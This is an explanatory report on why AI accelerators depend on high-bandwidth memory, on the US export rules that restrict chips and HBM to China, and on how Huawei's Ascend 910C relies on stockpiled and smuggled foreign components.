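# Chinese AI Accelerators and the High-Bandwidth Memory Shortage under US Export Controls

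## Why AI chips depend on fast memory

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative. Leading accelerators keep their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data far faster than ordinary computer memory. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, and in December 2024 it extended the restrictions to HBM. Chinese designers now use stockpiled or smuggled HBM, early domestic supplies, or slower memory. The research group Epoch AI considers HBM the main bottleneck in Huawei's production of AI chips in 2026.

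### Inside an accelerator

The word "chip" can mean one piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished device, called a package. An accelerator package contains one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and several stacks of HBM. Each stack is made of DRAM dies, and DRAM is the standard working memory of computers. The logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, usually another piece of silicon, which carries thousands of fine copper wires between them. A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 mm², so newer packages combine several. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks.

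The older H100, which began shipping in 2022, is simpler, and analysts often use it as the unit for comparing other chips. Nvidia (2022) describes a logic die of 814 mm² with 80 billion transistors, surrounded by five stacks of HBM3, the fourth of six HBM generations so far. The logic die also has a 50 MB cache, which is faster than the HBM. A large language model takes up tens or hundreds of gigabytes, so nearly all of it has to stay in the HBM. Two American companies, Cerebras and Groq, tried to avoid external memory by filling very large chips with on-chip memory. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that language models soon outgrew this memory and both companies had to add DRAM.

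HBM owes its speed to the number of its wires. The bandwidth of any memory interface follows from a short formula:

bandwidth (GB/s) = bus width (bits) × data rate per pin (Gb/s) ÷ 8

The bus width is the number of data pins, each of which carries one bit at a time, and dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. A stack of HBM3 has 1,024 data pins that run at up to 6.4 gigabits per second each, which gives 819 GB/s. A module of LPDDR5, the low-power DRAM common in phones and laptops, can run its pins at the same speed but has only 64 of them, so it delivers 51 GB/s. Ma and Patterson list these maximum figures, except for the LPDDR5 bus width, which is calculated from the formula.

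| Memory | Year introduced | Bus width (bits) | Rate per pin (Gb/s) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Capacity (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E, one stack | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 24 |
| HBM3, one stack | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 24 |
| HBM3E, one stack | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 48 |
| HBM4, one stack | 2026 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 2,048 | 64 |
| LPDDR5, one module | – | 64 | 6.4 | 51 | 16 |

The H100's five HBM stacks give it 5,120 data pins and a total bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, or about 5.2 gigabits per second per pin. Adding more stacks is hard in a flat package because the memory connects along the edges of the logic die, where space is limited. For HBM4, the standards body JEDEC doubled the width of each stack's interface. Ma and Patterson found that a gigabyte of HBM cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, while ordinary DDR4 memory became much cheaper.

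### Capacity, bandwidth and arithmetic

Three things limit what an accelerator can do, and a chip may be strong on one and weak on another. Memory capacity, in gigabytes, determines whether a model fits in memory. Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second, is the rate at which the logic die can read that memory. Peak arithmetic is the maximum number of calculations the chip can do per second, usually given in teraFLOPS (TFLOPS), or trillions of floating-point operations per second.

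An arithmetic rate means little unless the number format is given. FP16 and BF16 store each number in two bytes, FP8 in one byte, and FP4 in half a byte. INT8 also uses one byte but stores whole numbers. On the H100, FP8 halves the storage that FP16 needs and doubles the arithmetic rate, so shorter formats ease all three limits. They are less precise, though engineers keep finding ways to reduce the loss. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that a model with billions of weights, trained in a 4-bit format, reached accuracy comparable to FP8. The format gives each small block of numbers its own scale factor.

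Nvidia's page for the H100 lists 80 GB of memory, 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3,958 TFLOPS in FP8, but the last figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that works only when the weights contain zeros in a set pattern. Dense arithmetic, which doesn't use this shortcut, runs at half that rate, about 1,979 TFLOPS. The newer Rubin GPU, which Nvidia is now bringing into full production, has 288 GB of HBM4, 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth and 17,500 dense FP8 TFLOPS. That is 3.6 times the H100's capacity, 5.7 times its bandwidth and 8.8 times its dense arithmetic speed. Arithmetic speed has long grown faster than memory performance, and engineers call the result the memory wall.

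The roofline rule combines bandwidth and arithmetic in one estimate. He, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration*, give it in its usual form:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak arithmetic and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

Arithmetic intensity, or "operations per byte", is the number of calculations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. Dividing an H100's 1,979 TFLOPS by its 3.35 TB/s gives a threshold of about 590 operations per byte. A program below this threshold is bandwidth-bound and leaves part of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused. If the program is above the threshold, it is compute-bound, and faster memory would not help. This rule gives a best case, and in practice H100s usually reach only 80–85% of their peak arithmetic speed, according to *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online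 textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

### Prefill and decode

A language model consists mostly of large matrices of weights, the numbers set during training. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. If each weight occupies one byte, the chip performs two operations per byte for each token in a pass. An H100 therefore reaches its threshold of 590 operations per byte at about 295 tokens per pass.

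Running a trained model, called inference, has two stages. The first, prefill, processes the user's prompt and is limited mainly by the chip's computing speed. All the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so the chip can process hundreds or thousands of them in one pass and use each weight many times after reading it once. The second stage, decode, generates the answer and is limited mainly by memory bandwidth. Each new token depends on the one before it, so a single user's answer advances by one token per pass, and the chip has to reread every weight on each pass.

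A dense model with 70 billion weights, stored in FP8 at one byte each, fills 70 of the 80 GB of memory on a single H100. Reading the weights once at 3,350 GB/s takes about 21 milliseconds (ms). The arithmetic for one token is 140 billion operations, which the chip could finish in 0.07 ms.

| Task on one H100 | Time for the arithmetic | Time to read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of a 2,000-token prompt | 141 ms | 21 ms |
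| Decode of one token, one user | 0.07 ms | 21 ms |

Decode for a single user therefore takes at least 21 ms per token, which limits output to about 48 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units are idle for more than 99% of that time. Replacing the HBM with memory half as fast would slow decode to 42 ms per token, but prefill would still take 141 ms. Halving the arithmetic speed instead would double the prefill time and leave single-user decode unchanged. Epoch AI uses this difference to explain why Huawei gave one of its 2026 chips slower memory and designed it for prefill.

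Decode also makes up a growing share of the work. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate thoughts before they answer, and every token requires a decode step. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that future gains will come more from reducing data movement than from adding arithmetic.

### Batching and the KV cache

When companies serve models to the public, they group many users' requests into a batch, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each user. With 32 users, a 21 ms reading yields 32 tokens, or about 0.65 ms of reading per token. If the weights were the only data an H100 had to read, it could keep producing more tokens per second as users were added, up to roughly 295 users.

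Each user also brings data of their own. For every new token, the model's attention mechanism compares that token with all the earlier ones in the conversation. To avoid recomputing the earlier tokens, the system stores two sets of numbers for each of them, called keys and values. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* gives the size of this KV cache as:

KV cache (bytes) = 2 × bytes per number × head size × KV heads × layers × tokens

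Meta's Llama 3-70B has 80 layers and 8 KV heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism) of size 128, so at one byte per number it needs about 164 KB of memory for every token. In How To Scale Your Model, a conversation of 32,768 tokens takes up 5.3 GB and 240 such conversations take up 1.3 TB, compared with 70 GB for the model's weights.

The single H100 in the example has 10 GB left after storing the weights, enough for one conversation of this length or seven of 8,192 tokens. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory and a combined bandwidth of 26.8 TB/s, and can hold about 106 of the long conversations alongside the weights. Each decode step then reads the whole memory, which takes 24 ms, and nearly nine-tenths of the data is KV cache. Multiplying by the weights for all 106 users takes less than 1 ms, so memory bandwidth still limits the server even with a full batch.

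Larger batches do not solve this because each of these conversations has its own cache, so attention still performs few operations per byte however many users there are. Shrinking the cache works better. How To Scale Your Model estimated the maximum throughput of an older model, Llama 2-13B, for 64 users on eight of Google's TPU v5e accelerators. Reducing the cache to one-fifth of its size raised the estimate from 923 to 3,757 tokens per second. It also cut the memory required from 455 to 112 GB, which fits in the eight chips' combined 128 GB.

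Bigger models need much more memory. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia's research arm calculated in *Efficient LLM Inference* that serving Llama 3-405B to 32 users, each with 64,000 tokens of context, takes at least 881 GB, including 504 GB for the KV cache. With 32 users, the model performed about 42 operations per byte, still far below what current chips need to keep their arithmetic units busy.

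### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design to reduce arithmetic. Each layer has many smaller sub-networks called experts instead of one large block of weights, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes such a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Pro version has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them, about 3%, for each token.

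Using only some of the experts for each token saves arithmetic but not memory capacity, because any expert may be needed for the next token. Even at half a byte per weight, 1.6 trillion weights would fill the memory of ten H100s. Using fewer experts also saves bandwidth for a single user, but that saving shrinks as the batch grows, because different tokens use different experts. *XShare* (2026) reports that a batch of 32 tokens activated 62% of all experts and a batch of 64 activated 95%. The chips then have to read almost the whole model, yet each expert handles only a few tokens per reading. *The qs Inequality* (2026) notes that the experts also take up HBM that could have held KV caches, so the batch has to be smaller than for a dense model of similar quality.

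### What training needs

Training resembles prefill. The chips process very large batches, use each weight many times after reading it from memory, and are usually compute-bound in their matrix multiplications. Slow memory therefore hurts training less than decode. Capacity is a bigger problem, because training must store much more than the weights.

*SlideDP* (2026) breaks down the memory usually needed to train a model with 16-bit arithmetic. Each weight takes two bytes, and its gradient, which tells the training algorithm how to change it, takes two more. A more precise master copy of the weight adds four bytes, and the two running averages kept by the common Adam optimizer add eight. At 16 bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights needs 1,120 GB, the full memory of 14 H100s. *MegaTrain* (2026) leaves out the master copy and calculates a minimum of 840 GB.

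Training also requires memory for activations, the intermediate results that the system saves on the forward pass through the network and uses to compute gradients on the backward pass. Activations take up more memory as the batch size and text length increase. For a 13-billion-weight model, How To Scale Your Model estimates that they take around 2.5 TB, compared with 140 GB for weights and optimizer state. Engineers can save fewer activations and recompute the rest, which uses less memory but requires more arithmetic.

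No single accelerator can hold all this, so training also depends on the links between chips. The roofline rule applies here too, with link speed in place of memory bandwidth. An H100's NVLink connection to its neighbours carries 900 GB/s, about a quarter of what its own HBM delivers, and links between servers are slower. When several copies of a model train in parallel on different data, they have to add up their gradients at every step. When N participants combine a block of data, each sends and receives 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N times the block's size, according to the standard formula in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). The 16-bit gradients of a 70-billion-weight model take up 140 GB, so with many copies, each copy sends almost 280 GB per step and receives the same amount. Chips that cannot overlap this transfer with useful calculation sit idle until it finishes.

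During decode, chips send each other small but very frequent messages, so delay on the links matters more than the volume of data. Davies and colleagues found that chips sharing a model must synchronize within about one microsecond, or the waiting cancels out the benefit of fast memory.

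## The US export rules on AI chips and high-bandwidth memory

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules, which require a licence to send China any product above set technical thresholds. Under a "foreign direct product rule", BIS also claims authority over a foreign-made chip if its maker used certain American technology, software or tools. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) presumes that every chip has passed through at least one American tool. The chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan and the memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea are therefore subject to the same thresholds as American products.

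The first thresholds, in 2022, measured arithmetic and the links between chips. Since December 2024 they have also measured memory.

### Chip thresholds in 2022 and 2023

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered chips that met two conditions. A chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handled, had to be at least 4,800, and its links to other chips had to have a combined speed of at least 600 GB/s. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia responded with the A800, the same processor with its links slowed to 400 GB/s, which it could sell to China without a licence.

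In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test and introduced two measures that it still uses:

total processing performance (TPP) = dense operations per second (in trillions) × bits per number

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic dies (mm²)

Multiplying by the number of bits makes TPP comparable across formats. The H100's TPP, for example, is about 15,800 in both FP8 and FP16. A chip needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The density test stops buyers from assembling the same computing power out of many small, efficient chips. Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping weaker chips that had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

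Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit just below the band. The figures here follow from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 |

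Neither measure includes memory, so Nvidia could comply with the 2023 rule by cutting the H20's arithmetic speed to about a seventh of the H100's, while giving it faster memory. This made the H20 poor at training but very good at decode. With the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example, an H20 would take about 950 ms to process a 2,000-token prompt, compared with 141 ms for an H100. But it could read the weights in 17.5 ms instead of 21 ms, so it would write a single user's answer about a fifth faster.

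### The HBM rule of December 2024

Until the end of 2024, Chinese designers could also buy HBM by itself and package it with their own processors. BIS closed that route on 2 December 2024 with a limit on memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth of the stack (GB/s) ÷ area of the stack (mm²)

A stack needs a licence if the result is greater than 2 GB/s per mm². The area is that of the stack's footprint, whatever its height. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* works through an example with HBM2E and estimates that a stack covers between 100 and 125 mm². Dividing its bandwidth of 461 GB/s by 125 gives 3.7, and dividing it by 100 gives 4.6, about twice the limit in either case. The same areas give these results for later generations:

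| Memory, one stack | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Estimated density (GB/s per mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | 461 | 3.7–4.6 |
| HBM3 | 819 | 6.6–8.2 |
| HBM3E | 1,254 | 10.0–12.5 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 16.4–20.5 |

The Next Platform estimates that even HBM2, which dates from 2016, comes to about 3.1, and the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. HBM2E is well over the threshold, although *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the controls as covering anything more advanced than HBM2E.

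BIS limited bandwidth density rather than total bandwidth because designers could otherwise have used more small, slow stacks at little extra cost. The limit also applies to DRAM that doesn't follow the JEDEC standards for HBM, so a custom design can't avoid it. Ordinary memory is far below the limit. An LPDDR5 module with a bandwidth of 51 GB/s would have to fit into less than 26 mm² to exceed it. The threshold therefore doesn't stop Chinese companies from importing LPDDR, which some of the substitutes in later sections depend on.

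HBM that shares a package with a processor is exempt, provided that processing is the package's main function. The five stacks on an H100 count as part of the H100, and BIS judges the whole device by its TPP and performance density. A stack joined only to a control die, which manages its connections, still counts as HBM. Under the exemption, H20s with HBM3 could still be exported to China after the rule took effect, although Chinese companies could no longer buy the same stacks separately. The exemption also left room for abuse, and Patel and colleagues traced HBM that reached China attached to chips that did not work.

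BIS presumes that it will refuse licences for Chinese-owned companies and approve them for foreign-owned plants in China. A separate exception lets American and allied companies send HBM below 3.3 GB/s per mm² to packaging plants that such companies own and run. HBM2 qualifies for this exception but HBM2E does not, according to The Next Platform's estimates. Exporters did not have to comply with the HBM limit until 31 December, which gave Chinese buyers four weeks to add to their stockpiles.

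The same package aimed to stop China from making the memory. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) lists new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and 140 additions to the Entity List, a register of organizations that can receive American goods only under licence. BIS also redefined "advanced" DRAM, whose makers face limits on the tools they can buy. The criteria include a memory cell area below 0.0019 µm² and more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die (Holland & Knight, 2024). These vias are the vertical wires that connect the layers of an HBM stack.

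These tool controls have gaps. The United States routinely exempts Japanese and Dutch toolmakers because their governments run their own export controls, but Patel and colleagues found that those governments often matched American rules six months late or not at all. During the delay, Chinese factories could place rush orders for years' worth of equipment. CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, was still not on the Entity List in September 2025.

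### Licences for the H20 and H200

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, as did any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. This was the first time the memory on a finished accelerator had triggered a licence requirement. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

The administration changed course in July 2025 and promised to license the H20, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. Patel and colleagues report that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to rare earths, which China would export again only if Nvidia's sales resumed. By then Chinese officials had begun urging companies to avoid the H20, and the country's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia on 31 July over alleged security risks in the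 chip. In September the regulator told large technology firms to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker card Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

President Donald Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both conditions, though its TPP is more than three times the 2023 threshold. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that the chips first enter the United States, where the government collects a 25% tariff, before going to China.

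The Commerce Department approved sales quickly. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. By May 2026 the government had cleared 272,000 accelerators from Nvidia and AMD for Chinese customers, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), which relays Bloomberg figures. Some of the buyers were on a list of companies that the Pentagon says help the Chinese military.

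Few H200s reached Chinese buyers, because China requires its own import approval. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible as late as mid-July. That month Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should prefer Chinese processors for inference. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw this as temporary relief for a shortage of training capacity, with self-sufficiency still the goal. The first approved deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

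About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping H200-class chips to China and had no plans to resume. She gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips in the quarter ending 25 October.

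### New rules and bills in 2026

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres or buying through subsidiaries abroad. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it is based. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether the earlier rules had ever allowed sales to such companies.

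The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, then extended the controls to rented computing. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese parents. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Data centres that already supply more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that only recommend products or posts are exempt.

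The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts shipments to American-owned companies there if the exporter reports them. The rule makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced processors made abroad. Foundries must presume that such a design is a controlled data-centre chip, and BIS has removed some of the ways to prove otherwise. The rule leaves the HBM threshold unchanged.

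Congress may tighten the export rules further. The final House version of the annual defence bill includes three export-control measures, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require ways to verify where exported chips are. The MATCH Act aims to narrow the gap between American and allied controls on chipmaking tools. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December, and Congress had not passed it as of 9 December.

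For memory, the MATCH Act matters most. It would apply American restrictions to toolmakers in allied countries such as Japan and South Korea. The Korean journalist 고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, expects the act to make upgrades harder at the factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China. But it would also delay Chinese memory makers, and some analysts think the Korean companies would gain more from weaker competition than they would lose in China.

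### The dispute over the rules

Supporters argue that the HBM rule works because it targets China's weakest point. BIS reasoned in 2024 that Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM, so limiting memory would slow the whole effort to replace Nvidia. As evidence, Patel and colleagues note that Chinese negotiators in trade talks in 2025 asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Patel and colleagues also calculated that Chinese factories could make enough logic dies for more than 5 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips in 2026, but that domestic HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000.

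Patel and colleagues also predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascend chips in 2026. This was too pessimistic. Epoch AI now expects Huawei to make 1.5 million, half of them with slower memory that Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for leading models. Huawei could design around part of the HBM shortage, but only by accepting lower performance.

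Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own industry while American companies lose their customers. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 but soon returned, made this case for years and lobbied for looser controls. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). James concludes that the H200 came too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already taken over the market. BIS itself has said that China responded to the earlier controls by funding research, new factories and domestic toolmakers. The Chinese government has a different objection, and protested against the three bills in July (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

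The two sides disagree most about what China would have done without the controls. The Chinese government had wanted an independent chip industry for decades before 2022, and it held back H200s that the US government was willing to let Nvidia sell. That weakens the claim that looser rules would have kept the market for Nvidia. But Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful Nvidia product allowed under the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price.

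## Huawei's Ascend 910C and its stockpiled foreign parts

By the time the December 2024 rule cut off HBM sales to China, Chinese companies had bought millions of stacks. Most of Huawei's share went into the Ascend 910C, its strongest AI chip in 2025. Many 910Cs also contain logic dies that TSMC made and Huawei obtained through another company.

### Two dies in one package

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) gives Huawei's specifications for the Ascend 910C. The package holds two identical logic dies and eight 16 GB stacks of HBM. Each logic die has 24 cores for matrix arithmetic and 48 smaller ones for other operations.

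| | One 910C die | Whole 910C | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic area (mm²) | 666 | 1,331 | 814 |
| Dense FP16 (TFLOPS) | 376 | 752 | 989 |
| Dense 8-bit arithmetic (TFLOPS) | 752 | 1,504 | 1,979 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 64 | 128 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.35 |

The 8-bit figures are for INT8 on the 910C, which doesn't support FP8, and for FP8 on the H100. The 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's arithmetic speed but needs 1.6 times as much silicon, partly because its 7 nm-class process packs transistors less densely. Its memory is almost as fast as the H100's, and larger. With the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example, a 910C would take at least 186 ms to process a 2,000-token prompt, against 141 ms on an H100, but it could write each token of the answer almost as fast (22 ms against 21 ms). It would also have 58 GB left for KV caches, enough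 for ten conversations of 32,768 tokens, while the H100 has room for one.

The H100 was already old by 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compares the 910C with Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell GPU with more than three times the 910C's arithmetic speed, 2.5 times its memory bandwidth and 1.5 times its memory capacity.

### Why Huawei joined two older dies

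The 910C is essentially two of Huawei's previous chips, the Ascend 910B, side by side. Tom's Hardware gives the 910B's logic die as 21.32 by 31.22 mm, or about 666 mm². Huawei had already enlarged the die from 456 mm² in the original Ascend 910, and the practical limit on die size of about 850 mm² left little room to enlarge it again. Huawei could not move to a denser manufacturing process either, because US rules have barred TSMC from making its designs since 2020, and SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, was still struggling with its own 7 nm-class process.

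Joining two finished dies doubled the arithmetic, memory and bandwidth without a new die design, and Huawei could use the same stock of dies for either chip. The packaging could also stay fairly simple. Researcher Lennart Heim, whose analysis Wccftech reports, expected each die to keep its own silicon interposer, with an ordinary organic substrate connecting the two. Organic substrates are cheaper and easier to make than one very large interposer, but their wires are coarser, so fewer fit between the dies.

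This approach uses more power. Huawei has never published specifications for the 910B chip itself, and *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) uses a third-party estimate of 400 W. Two would draw about 800 W, while Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 W. By those figures, the 910C needs around 50% more power than the H100 for the same amount of arithmetic.

The link between the dies is also slow compared with the memory. Huawei rates it at 540 GB/s, or 270 GB/s in each direction. *StrataCL* (Hu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured 210 GB/s in one direction, with a delay of 0.2 microseconds. Each die can read its own HBM at almost eight times that speed. Huawei's engineers therefore assign work to each die separately, as if the package were two accelerators with 64 GB each.

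The 70-billion-weight model doesn't fit in 64 GB, so each die must hold half of it. Fetching the other half of the weights from the other die would take 167 ms per token. Engineers avoid this by having each die multiply only by the weights in its own memory, so that the dies exchange only the much smaller intermediate results. In the usual way of splitting a model like Llama 3-70B, the dies exchange 8,192 numbers per token twice in each of the 80 layers. At two bytes per number and the measured speed and delay, this takes about 0.05 ms for a single token. For a 2,000-token prompt, the dies exchange 5.2 GB in each direction, which takes 25 ms. That adds 13% to the prefill time unless the chip can calculate and transfer data at the same time.

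### The teardown

TechInsights (2025), a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of a 910C. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October that TechInsights had examined multiple samples and concluded that TSMC made the logic dies. The article also reported that the memory was HBM2E, from Samsung in some samples and SK Hynix in others. HBM2E fits Huawei's specified bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s, which requires 400 GB/s from each of eight stacks, because an HBM2E stack can supply up to 461 GB/s.

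A teardown can identify who made the parts in the chips examined, but not when Huawei acquired those parts or what share of all 910Cs contain them. Bloomberg wrote only that "at least some" of the processors did. Even if half of all 910Cs had dies from SMIC, two chips picked at random would both contain TSMC dies a quarter of the time.

Production estimates are less direct evidence, but they give a better idea of the share of dies made in China. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis thought that TSMC had made the vast majority of the 910C dies Huawei had used. By September, it expected SMIC to make enough dies for 1 million 910Cs that year, though Huawei did not have enough memory to finish that many. Chinese-made dies may therefore be much more common in later 910Cs than in the ones TechInsights opened.

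### Dies bought through Sophgo

Huawei got around the ban on buying from TSMC by using Sophgo, another Chinese chip company, as an intermediary. It bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers this way, according to an April 2025 SemiAnalysis article. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies in all, so each die cost roughly $170. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after a diverted die was discovered, according to Particle News, and SemiAnalysis wrote that TSMC faced a $1 billion fine. SemiAnalysis also mentioned a rumour that Huawei was still getting wafers through a different company, but could not verify it.

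Each 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for 1.45 million chips. But some packages fail during assembly, and a failed package usually wastes both dies and all eight memory stacks. If 80% of packages work, the total falls to 1.16 million, and every die that went into a 910B reduces it further.

### From HBM stacks to finished chips

Published figures for the HBM stockpile range from about 11 million to 13 million stacks, mainly because they count different things. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks directly, including 7 million in the month between the HBM rule's announcement and its compliance deadline. Other suppliers and routes bring the total to 13 million. Samsung had failed to win much business from Western accelerator makers and had memory to sell.

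A 910C uses eight HBM stacks, so 13 million stacks would be enough for 1.6 million chips. SemiAnalysis quotes this figure, which requires that every package works and that Huawei gets all the memory. With a packaging yield of 80%, the stockpile would be enough for 1.3 million chips, or 1.14 million if it held only Samsung's 11.4 million stacks.

Epoch AI also assumes that 80% of the memory went to Huawei, and subtracts what the company used in late 2024 and 2025, including memory lost in failed packages. Epoch AI calculates in gigabytes, and the table shows the equivalent number of 16 GB stacks.

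| Step | HBM stacks (millions) |
|---|---|
| Foreign stockpile | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, four stacks each | 1.5 |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs, eight stacks each | 6.1 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

The remaining 2.8 million stacks would make 350,000 chips without losses, or 280,000 at the same yield. The second figure is much less certain than the size of the original stockpile because it depends on a small difference between two large quantities. A packaging yield of 70% would lower that figure to 150,000 chips, and a yield of 90% would raise it to 410,000. If Huawei had received all 13 million stacks, it would have enough left for 540,000 chips.

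### Smuggled memory

Chinese companies have continued to obtain foreign HBM since the rule took effect. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that chipmakers increasingly rely on grey-market memory, which typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay (*Exclusive-China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, 2026). *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarizes The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea* (November 2026), for which reporters interviewed smugglers and Huawei customers. According to that summary, Huawei has told some customers that a future flagship chip will largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

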